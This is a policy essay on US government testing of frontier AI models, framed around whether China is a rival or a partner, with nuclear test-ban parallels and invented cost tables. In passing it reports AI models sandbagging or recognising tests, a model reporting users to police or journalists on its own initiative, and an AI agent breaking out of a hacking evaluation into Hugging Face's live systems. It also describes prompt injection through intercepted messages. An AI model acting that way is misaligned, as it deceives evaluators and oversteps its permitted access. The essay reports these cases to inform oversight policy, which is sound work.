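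A stolen model would also lose value with time. UK AISI estimated that Chinese developers are four to seven months behind in hacking. If so, stealing a newly released model would save them about that long, and stealing one still six months from release would save them about a year. That is a reason to test unreleased models first and guard them best, and it helps officials decide how much security to ask of a company for a particular model.

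#### Measuring the gap

Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, AsiaOne reported. Testers need to check whether the laboratories are keeping that lead, because companies on both sides have reasons to misreport it. DeepSeek wants to appear as capable as the Americans, and an American company that wants fewer rules may prefer to appear close to losing.

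Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models helps with particular decisions. Chip restrictions are supposed to widen the gap, so if it narrows for a year after officials tighten them, the restrictions may be failing, or Chinese engineers may have found ways to do more with less computing power. For a decision like the pause in encryption research, the gap in the relevant ability matters more than an overall average, because a country could be eight months behind in general but only two weeks behind in the mathematics of encryption.

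Talks can help with the measuring, even on the most suspicious view of them. Former US officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The people in the room have to understand what they hear, though. A Chinese engineer who mentions that some task has become too easy to be worth testing has revealed something quite important, and a trade negotiator would probably miss it. (The Chinese side can of course learn from the Americans in the same way.)

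#### Giving defenders time

A test before release can show which kinds of attack a new model makes easier, so defenders can patch those weaknesses first. How much time they have also depends on the gap between American and Chinese models. Suppose testers finish on March 1, the American company releases its model with safeguards on May 15, and an open-weight Chinese model reaches the same level four months later, in mid-September. From then on, anyone can use those capabilities without safeguards.

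A hospital that hears about the problem in early March instead of on May 15 has six and a half months to prepare for September instead of four. The extra time could easily decide whether a small hospital with two IT staff gets the work done, but only if the warning is specific. Those two people can start work if they learn that the model is very good at breaking into old remote-access software, but not if they learn only that it exceeds a classified threshold.

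#### Checking models before military use

An opponent will try to deceive any model that the armed forces use. Budd's letter mentions malicious prompts and poisoned data from hostile states. If a model summarizes intercepted messages, for example, an opponent who expects the Americans to intercept a message can put instructions for the model in it. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because ordinary messages don't contain such instructions. Testers have to act as the opponent and invent new attacks, as the American institute did in its hijacking study.

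The United States would still need testing under the agreement that Bessent described, with a human involved in every major military action. An officer with four minutes to approve a model's recommendation can check it effectively only if he knows when the model tends to be wrong, and he can learn that only from testing. If China is a rival, the United States would want this knowledge even if China ignored the agreement from the first day.

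### If China is a partner

#### A shared measure of danger

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident for the new incident channel, who will staff it or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, if an American model escaped from a test and probed a Chinese power company, Washington might consider it a minor embarrassment while Beijing considered it sabotage.

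A limit on models needs even more precision. If an agreement covers any model that can break into a certain simulated network, the two sides must also agree on the tools, number of attempts and computing budget the model gets in the test. Otherwise the two governments could report different success rates for the same model, both accurate, because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

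#### Showing that American models meet the limit

China would have to believe that American companies were complying, and it can't download Claude or GPT to check for itself. It would put little trust in a company's own statement. It would put somewhat more in a statement from a government body that had run an agreed test, especially if the body's methods were public and Chinese experts had watched it test a different model. The center's research with OpenMined on testing models without exposing confidential data may eventually help, since an American company won't give its model's parameters to a Chinese inspector.

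#### Judging China's evidence

If a Chinese ministry reported that a new model had failed every dangerous task, American officials would need to ask how hard the testers had tried, whether the model had recognized the test, and whether customers would get the same version. Competent testers ask American developers the same questions, so testing models at home is good practice for checking Chinese reports. Even an honest partner makes mistakes, and wrongly accusing it of deception could end an agreement that both sides wanted to keep.

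#### Sending people who have done the tests

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes this argument best. It concludes that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". That description fits the autumn of 2026. The leaders have endorsed a dialogue three times, and the two countries have a way to call each other, but they have not agreed on what would be a reason to call.

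Diplomats need technical experts to negotiate specific limits on AI models. An expert can tell when a proposed limit is useless because the test behind it will be too easy within months, or when a modest-sounding demand would reveal how an American company trains its models. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive, but even that requires experts to judge what is sensitive.

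### What nuclear test bans can teach

The Americans and Soviets faced a version of this problem with nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, before their governments began to negotiate a ban, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect cheating. They agreed that about 170 stations on land, some ships and a right to inspect suspicious sites could catch explosions down to about five kilotons. Within months, new American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Soviets suspected that the new findings were a political trick.

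Washington then paid for a great deal of seismology research. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

A treaty of 1974 is the closer parallel to a limit on AI models, since it capped underground tests at 150 kilotons instead of banning them. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude of the shock:

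magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. Commonly used figures are about 3.92 and 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where shocks lose less energy as they travel. A Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit therefore registers a magnitude of about 6.08. Using the Nevada figures for that magnitude would give a yield of more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit.

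In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violating the treaty, and many seismologists objected that the government's estimates didn't allow enough for the difference in geology. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force two years later.

AI test scores depend on the test setup, much as seismic readings of a nuclear test depend on the rock. For instance, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell when the center left out its developer's prompt. If two governments agreed on a limit and then tested in their own ways, each could accuse the other in good faith of breaking it. To resolve this, they could hold something like the 1988 exchange, with both teams testing the same model and finding out why their scores differ. An open-weight model would suit the first attempt because both sides can already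 download it and neither would have to reveal a secret.

#### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries, but an AI model is a file, and nobody in Washington can detect from a distance what a model in a Chinese data center can do. Satellite images and power records may reveal that a large data center exists, but not whether it is being used to train a model to hack or to translate.

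The file is also easy to copy and change. Cryptography can prove that the model an inspector tested is identical to the one in use, but it can't prove that there isn't another model somewhere else. A model's abilities can also change after the test, unlike a bomb's yield. Z.ai used only further training to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking.

Unlike a bomb, an AI model can also sandbag, performing below its real ability because it is being tested. And an inspector with enough access to be sure about a model might also have enough access to steal it, which makes private companies much less willing to host inspectors than the operators of a nuclear test site.

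Testing alone therefore can't verify an agreement with a government determined to cheat. Washington would also need spies, records of chip sales and inspections of data centers. But testing can catch careless violations, and it can help two governments reassure each other if both want to comply.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can examine them at home without China's permission, while China can't do the same with the best American models. This advantage has no counterpart in the nuclear case. It could change, since China introduced new AI export controls in autumn 2026, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged in October that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. If Beijing did close its best models, American testers would lose much of what they now learn without China's cooperation, and talks about access would become much more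 valuable.

### Who tests models in China

China has no single counterpart with which the center could exchange methods. The closest equivalent on paper is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). It is a network of existing institutions. In July 2026 it organized a closed-door session in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

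Several other bodies do the testing and set the rules for it:

- **CAICT**, a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. Its second version, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- **Shanghai AI Lab**, a government-backed research institution, has published evaluations of frontier risks with Concordia AI. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry.
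- **TC260**, the main standards body for AI safety, set up a dedicated working group in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab.
- **The Beijing AI Safety Institute** has built a tool for auditing the security of AI agents.
- **Concordia AI** runs its own monitoring platform for frontier risks and in August 2026 reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

*AI Safety in China* reports that at the group's first meeting, Zhou called for international cooperation, including ways for countries to recognize one another's evaluation results. Such recognition would be a large step because governments would have to trust foreign testers. Zhou's call is also the most direct Chinese invitation to the kind of work the center does. According to an earlier issue of the newsletter, a report connected with the World Internet Conference, a forum close to China's internet regulator,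 went further and proposed shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, with emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments.

It is less clear how much these bodies do in practice. CAICT publishes its results without naming the models. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists tests of smartphones and development platforms alongside a measure of how independently AI can write code. Most of this work is closer to product certification than to the center's attacks on ChatGPT Agent.

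Skeptics have other evidence too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy everywhere. DeepSeek did not join a later round of domestic commitments. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about political content. Two months later, however, Concordia AI reported that China's internet regulator had identified loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

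A rival that wanted to look responsible might set up the same bodies as a sincere partner, so their existence is weak evidence of China's motives, and their results would be better evidence. If CAICT began to publish bad scores for named Chinese models, despite some harm to Chinese companies, it would be harder to believe that China is a rival. American testers are best able to tell whether such scores were honest, because they could download many of the models and test them.

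Legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have urged China to set up a center to assess open-source models, partly because China lacks a way to monitor foreign ones for backdoors. Lutnick asked the American center to address the same concern about Chinese models.

### The international network

The allied countries can already work on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its first joint exercise, in 2024, was a small version of the 1988 experiment. American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared their methods.

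If ten countries report results the same way and state the number of attempts and the model version, a small country can use a British result without repeating the test. This kind of work also gives the center methods that are not purely American, which would be easier to propose to Beijing than methods from the National Security Agency.

China was not among the network's founders. It has started its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The US government dismissed the United Nations' scientific panel on AI as an overreach. So there is currently no obvious forum that both American and Chinese testers would belong to.

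The two governments may not need a signed agreement at first. The center posts its draft guidance publicly, and engineers at CAICT can already download the paper on statistics. If testers in both countries reported their results in compatible ways, later talks would have a better starting point.

### Which kind of testing serves which case

| Task | Matters most if China is | Suitable kind of test |
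|---|---|---|
| Estimate the damage from a stolen model | A rival | Secret tasks, with knowledge of foreign hackers |
| Measure the gap between the countries | A rival | The same tasks for both countries' models; results can be public |
| Tell defenders what to patch | A rival | Secret details with a usable public summary |
| Define a limit or a serious incident | A partner | Published method, agreed with the other side |
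| Judge the other side's evidence | A partner | Published method, with questions the model has not seen |

The NSA's classified benchmark is useful if China is a rival, because it can include real weaknesses in American systems and real Chinese techniques. Those contents also mean that nobody can ever show it to a Chinese delegation. If China is a partner, the center's published methods are useful, since an agreement can't rest on a test that one party isn't allowed to see.

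Published methods and secret tests are both useful whether China is a rival or a partner. Published methods produce the best-known measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models, which China hawks want as much as anyone. Under an agreement, the NSA's secret tasks would be a useful private check on whether companies had trained their models to do well on the agreed test. A sensible arrangement would disclose what is tested and how it is scored but keep the tasks themselves secret, as a school exam does.

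Asia Society expects proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Chinese regulators, and thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists in cyber, biology and chemistry is more promising. Cyber is awkward because both governments hack each other and neither wants to describe how it measures hacking skill. Biology and chemistry, which are the center's field rather than the NSA's, are easier. Neither government gains if a terrorist learns to make a toxin, and the two sides could compare how they run an uplift study on a harmless task without exchanging any dangerous questions.

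During 2026 Washington built up the two kinds of testing capacity in the wrong proportion for its own diplomacy. From June it moved authority over testing towards the intelligence agencies, while from September it was arranging to compare testing methods with China. Bessent's Treasury both helps to build the classified benchmark and leads the talks. If China accepts his offer to exchange practices, he will have to send people who know the methods and are free to discuss them. Most of those people work at the center, and in October three of its senior officials were due to leave for the White House.

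## Whether the benefits outweigh the costs in both cases

American officials disagree about whether China is a rival or a partner in AI, and they may go on disagreeing for years. If testing capacity is worth having either way, they can build it now and keep arguing. The case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If China is a rival, the capacity to test American models benefits the United States, for example by showing what a thief would gain from stealing one.
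2. If China is a partner, the capacity also brings a benefit, for example by letting Americans judge Chinese test results.
3. In each case the costs are smaller than the benefit.
4. So the government does not need to settle China's intentions before it builds the capacity.

Most objections to government testing are objections to the third premise, though a few challenge the first two.

### Dominance, with invented numbers

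In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is better in every case. A driver who knows the coast road is faster than the highway in both rain and sunshine can take it without checking the forecast.

The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. Zero is the result of building nothing.

| | China is a rival | China is a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 8 | 6 |
| Fixed cost | 1 | 1 |
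| Costs specific to the case | 3 | 2 |
| Net result | 4 | 3 |

The fixed cost, which is money for staff, computers and secure rooms, is small. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) proposed $59.2 million a year for the center, about 0.05% of private American investment in AI in 2024. The costs that differ between the two cases include delayed releases and stolen secrets, which do more harm if China is a rival.

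Building the capacity is better than building nothing in both cases, since the result is 4 if China is a rival and 3 if it isn't, compared with zero for building nothing. If p is the probability that China is a rival, the expected result is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which is positive for any probability p.

Suppose long release delays raise the rival-case cost from 3 to 8. The result in that case is 8 − 1 − 8, or minus 1, so dominance fails. The expected result becomes 3 − 4p, which is positive only if p is below 75%. An official who is 60% sure that China is a rival should still build the capacity, but one who is 90% sure should not. They would first have to settle whether China is a rival, which the dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

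The argument also assumes that building the capacity doesn't change China's intentions. The table doesn't account for such a change because each result is relative to building nothing in the same case. Suppose a world with a partner is worth 10 points more than a world with a rival. If American testing somehow turned a partner into a rival, the United States would end up with 4 points instead of 10.

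The little available evidence suggests the opposite. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED, in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could start exploring a similar cross-border framework with China once Trump had signed the June order. Those talks had been on hold while the administration settled its own policy. Domestic testing seems to have made talks easier to begin, though a single anonymous source is weak evidence.

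### Release delays

Trump rejected a 90-day review in May because he feared losing ground to China. AI companies and David Sacks, his former AI czar, had warned that a review that long would be too burdensome for a fast-moving industry, WIRED reported. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump settled on a maximum of 30 days.

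In British tests, Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones in hacking. If each day of review shortened that lead by a day, a 90-day review would use up two fifths to three quarters of it, and a 30-day review a seventh to a quarter. On that assumption, anyone who believes the US is in an AI race with China should have opposed the first draft.

But each day of review should shorten the lead by much less than a day. The company's engineers can keep training the next model and use the unreleased one in their own work. The company also needs time for its own final checks, and if the government tests during the same weeks, the release may not be delayed at all. This works less well if officials insist on testing a nearly finished model, as they reportedly do, because the company has fewer checks left to run by then.

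If China is a partner, losing a few weeks of the lead matters less. Delay still hurts hospitals and software companies, which have to wait for a model that could find flaws in their systems.

A review with no firm end is more worrying than a 30-day one. The Brennan Center pointed out that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while the testers are still working or disagree with the developer about a fix. The two longest known interruptions of 2026 both happened outside the 30-day window, and neither had a published end date when it began. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and one source put the pause in Anthropic's encryption research at nearly two months.

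An accident would also cause delay. Egan and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where the US stopped approving new reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island, where nobody died, and Chernobyl. If testing prevented one comparable scare in AI, it would save far more time than it used. Nobody can say how likely that is, so the comparison is a reason to accept short delays rather than long ones.

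### Theft from the government

An agency that tests secret models becomes a target for spies, as the Congressional Research Service warned. The government's record adds to this concern. In May 2023, state-backed Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud systems and read US government email. Egan and colleagues write that a federal review board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft, which had published a wrong explanation of the breach.

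That example also counts against leaving everything with companies, because the stolen email was in a company's care. Spies are already trying to steal models from AI developers, so a government copy should be judged by how much risk it adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 5% chance each year of losing a model to theft and a government copy has a separate 1% chance. The chance of at least one theft rises from 5% to just under 6%. If the government's security were as bad as the company's, it would rise to nearly 10%.

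Trump's order makes developers' access agreements subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger from the government's own staff). Wiley (2026) noted in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* that the details, including how officials would protect a model's parameters, were still to come. The August framework's high-security environment and user logs are a decent start, but outsiders can't check them.

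The government doesn't need a copy of the model for many tests, because the model can stay on the developer's computers. But the developer then sees the questions, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy. This hardly matters for a public chemistry benchmark, but if a question is based on a classified weakness in the power grid, the government has to run the model in its own secure room, which creates a risk that the model will be stolen.

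The NSA might also reduce the risk of theft at the companies. Three days after the order, Trump told the NSA and other agencies to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that work succeeds, the government could prevent more theft than it makes possible. Preventing theft would be most valuable if China is a rival, because a theft would then do the most damage.

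### False assurance

A weak test can be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that ordinary precautions, such as staged releases and monitoring, prevent harm from half of those. Without a test, 50 models cause harm. These numbers are invented too:

| | Precautions kept | Precautions dropped for models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | – |
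| Weak test, catches 20 of the 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Better test, catches 60 of the 100 | 20 | 40 |

The weak test helps as long as officials and companies stay careful. If they relax whenever a model passes, the weak test does more harm than having no test, but the better test is still worth running.

Real tests can become weak quickly. The Next Web (2026) reported a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a cofounder of Armadin, which attacks clients' systems to find weaknesses, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thought the tests were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells an alternative to such benchmarks, but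 the British institute's experience with its own hacking ranges supports his claim about how quickly tests become too easy.

Those tests fail because they are too easy, but a high score at least warns people that the model is capable. The problem is worse when a model behaves well because it has recognized the test. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) describes an outside organization that tested a Claude model for misalignment, meaning goals or behavior its developer did not intend. The testers concluded that they could learn little because the model was so aware of being tested. They reported this instead of giving the model a pass, as testers should.

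*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that evaluating risks from human misuse may be easier than evaluating risks from misaligned AI, which may prove intractable. That fits the center's record, which is better on hacking and jailbreaks than on deception. The government would therefore mislead people if it certified a model as "safe", even if every test were good. It could instead report a specific result without misleading them, such as that the model failed to produce a working exploit in 50 attempts with safeguards off.

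Secrecy makes false assurance more likely. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued that outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators' assumptions are sound or even whether they are competent. He also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model. If a court decided it wasn't, testing would weaken one of the company's main reasons to be careful. The government could avoid this by stating in every testing agreement that a test result is not a defense in court.

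### Capture by the companies

A tester is captured when it serves the people it is supposed to examine. Capture mostly weakens the first two premises, because a captured tester brings little benefit in either case. It would understate to American officials how much a stolen model mattered, and Chinese officials would have no reason to believe its reports.

One worry is that government testers will be too lenient with developers. Egan and colleagues, who want a much bigger center, say that its success depends on good relations with developers, since they share information voluntarily. They also report that the best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 came with $164,000 a year, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. A government tester who hopes to move to OpenAI may not want to embarrass it.

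The companies also have influence with the president. WIRED reported that Trump approved the order when he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. The Brennan Center noted that some developers had made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Governments normally consult industry about voluntary programs. A developer being able to get a bad test result changed by calling the White House would be much worse, but no public evidence shows that this has happened.

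The center's technical record so far is evidence against capture. Its staff found and reported serious flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, which the companies fixed. But the center has published very little criticism of American companies that the companies had not already disclosed, so outsiders can see the cases where everyone cooperated but can't tell whether the center kept quiet about others.

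More money would help, because a tester who can buy its own computing power doesn't need Anthropic to donate it. Testing every major developer in the same way would also help. At present, a company that looks hard for problems and reports them can seem more dangerous than a rival that says nothing. Egan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which in some of Anthropic's tests tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists when its instructions encouraged it to take initiative. Anthropic disclosed this and was criticized for it. Several rival models sometimes did the same in later tests. If a government tester had published results for all of them on the same day, Anthropic would have had less reason to regret the disclosure.

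### Political use against one company

A president who dislikes a company could use a test result, or a secret label based on one, to punish it. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 makes this risk hard to dismiss. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and a federal judge concluded that the supply chain label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The Fable directive followed in June, although the administration's allies denied any connection.

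Neither action needed a government test, since the Pentagon used procurement rules and the Commerce Department used export controls. Political punishment therefore doesn't depend on testing capacity. Testing might even make it harder, because a company could cite a good result from the government's own staff.

Testing only hinders political favoritism if someone other than the president's appointees can see the result. Londoño wrote that when the criteria are secret, people will suspect cronyism if a favored company's model passes and political motives if a disfavored company's model fails. Even when the suspicion is wrong, it does damage because other companies change their behavior in response.

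Political fights also weaken the testers. When parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the Pentagon dispute, the government was punishing Anthropic, whose best model its own experts most needed to understand. That does serious harm for almost no gain if China is a rival. If China is a partner, it would have reason to doubt any American report on Anthropic, since it couldn't tell whether a bad score reflected the model or politics.

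### Finding weapons in the name of safety

Testers can only find out whether a model can break into a power company by getting it to try. If it succeeds, they have a working attack. The NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, may be tempted to keep the attack for its own use. The Congressional Research Service says Trump's order directs agencies to assess how models might serve offensive as well as defensive cyber operations.

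Unlike the other objections, this one can count for or against testing, depending on China's intentions. An American official who sees China as a rival may count new weapons as a benefit of testing. If China is a partner, the same weapons give it a reason to treat talk of safety as a cover. Even if China is a rival, the gain may be short-lived, because Chinese hackers with a slightly older model could find the same flaw in American systems while the NSA kept it secret.

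The encryption discoveries show the problem on a larger scale. The NSA is considering limits on ordinary customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict this use. Such limits hinder criminals, but they also hinder independent researchers who would have reported the flaws, and they leave a larger share of the knowledge with the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes. The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

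Testing can also cause attacks directly. In summer 2026 an AI system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a hacking evaluation and used it to get into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, by one of the center's founders, says Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also disclosed that its AI tools had breached other companies. Every organization that starts running such tests adds a place where this can happen.

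Better containment can reduce the accidents. To limit the temptation to keep software flaws as weapons, the government could require testers to report every flaw they find to the software's maker within, say, 30 days, unless an official outside the NSA approves an exception in writing. The cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered already exists to coordinate patches, so it could receive the reports. Under such a rule, the government would give up a few weapons in the rival case to keep the tests credible in the partner case, and American hospitals would get their patches in both.

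### Private evaluators

Even if public testing is better than doing nothing, it may not be better than paying private evaluators to do the work. Some of the existing ones are very good. METR, a nonprofit, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and publishes its findings. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that METR also accepts free computing credits from the companies it works with, and proposes a network of independent institutes with stable funding of their own.

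Private groups can hire faster than the government, pay more, and share the cost of a test among several customers. In *Send Them In*, Leicht calls for Washington to strengthen outside evaluators and secure their access to the companies. He warns that too large a role for security agencies would put power far from democratic oversight. These arguments hold for tests that use only public knowledge, such as whether a model can fix software or resist common jailbreaks, and the government has little reason to run all such tests itself.

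The savings shrink as the tests get more dangerous. EquiStamp, a company that develops tests, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value as soon as somebody patched it. One frontier company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which risks causing the incidents that testers are trying to prevent.

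The US government already knows about some unpublished flaws because its intelligence agencies look for them. It also knows which steps in making a weapon are hard. It can't publish this knowledge or share it with an ordinary contractor. UK AISI says state evaluators are uniquely able to use such information in their tests. Egan and colleagues argue that a thorough assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks requires government expertise and classified data.

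Classified information can change how a tester interprets the same score. Suppose a model gives a novice nine of the ten steps for making a toxin. A private tester with public sources might report that the model is 90% of the way to being dangerous. A government chemist may know that every group that tried the missing step has failed at it, so the model has added little. Or the chemist may know that the missing step is easy and that the model has already provided the difficult part.

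Contractors with security clearances can do some of this work under government supervision. The budget that Egan and colleagues propose reflects this division, with $34.2 million for 100 employees, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The outside share is much larger than in IFP's estimate, but most of the money would still go to staff.

Suppose, again with invented payoffs, that relying wholly on private evaluators would yield 3 if China is a rival and 1 if it is a partner. Public testing, which yields 4 and 3, would also be better than this in both cases. If private evaluators would instead yield 2 and 5, perhaps because Chinese officials trusted a nonprofit more than a US agency, neither option would be better in both cases, and the choice would depend on whether China is a rival or a partner. A mixture would probably be better than either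 option alone. Private groups would run the unclassified tests, while the government would keep the classified ones and enough staff to check the private groups' work.

### Building the capacity and using it

The case for hiring testers doesn't carry over to everything officials might do with them. Some uses pay whatever China wants, and others don't. The net values here are again invented, and they leave out the fixed cost of 1:

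| Use | China is a rival | China is a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for ten days while its developer finishes its own checks | 3 | 2 |
| Hold a finished model back for six months on suspicion | −5 | −1 |
| Show Chinese testers how a benchmark works | −1 | 3 |
| Keep newly found software flaws for American spies | 2 | −3 |

The ten-day test alone would cover the fixed cost in both cases, leaving net benefits of 2 and 1. Officials can therefore build the capacity and run such tests without deciding what China wants. The six-month hold is a mistake in both cases. For the last two uses, officials do have to decide what China wants, so the dominance argument only lets them postpone that question.

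The testing capacity would almost certainly be worth having if officials used it only when the benefits exceeded the harms. They won't be that careful, so a fair calculation has to include the bad uses that the capacity makes more likely. Suppose having testers raised the chance of a six-month hold by 50 percentage points. The net benefit would fall by 2.5 to minus 0.5 in the rival case, and by 0.5 to plus 0.5 in the partner case. Having the capacity would then no longer be the better choice in both cases, even though the testers did their job well.

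There is very little evidence on whether testers make such decisions more or less likely. The Fable directive suggests that officials will restrict a model without showing a test result, in which case testers could hardly make things worse. But VandeHei connects the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models with occasional slowdowns, which might not have happened without that scrutiny, though some may have been wise.

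This makes the third premise the weakest. The first two require only some benefit in each case, and much of that benefit doesn't depend on China. The third holds only if officials keep the costs down every year, under presidents with different grudges, and so far officials have kept secret most of the information that would show whether they are doing so. The premise is weakest in the rival case, where a long delay or a theft does the most damage. People who are sure that China is a rival therefore have the most reason to demand well-guarded test rooms and short reviews with fixed deadlines.
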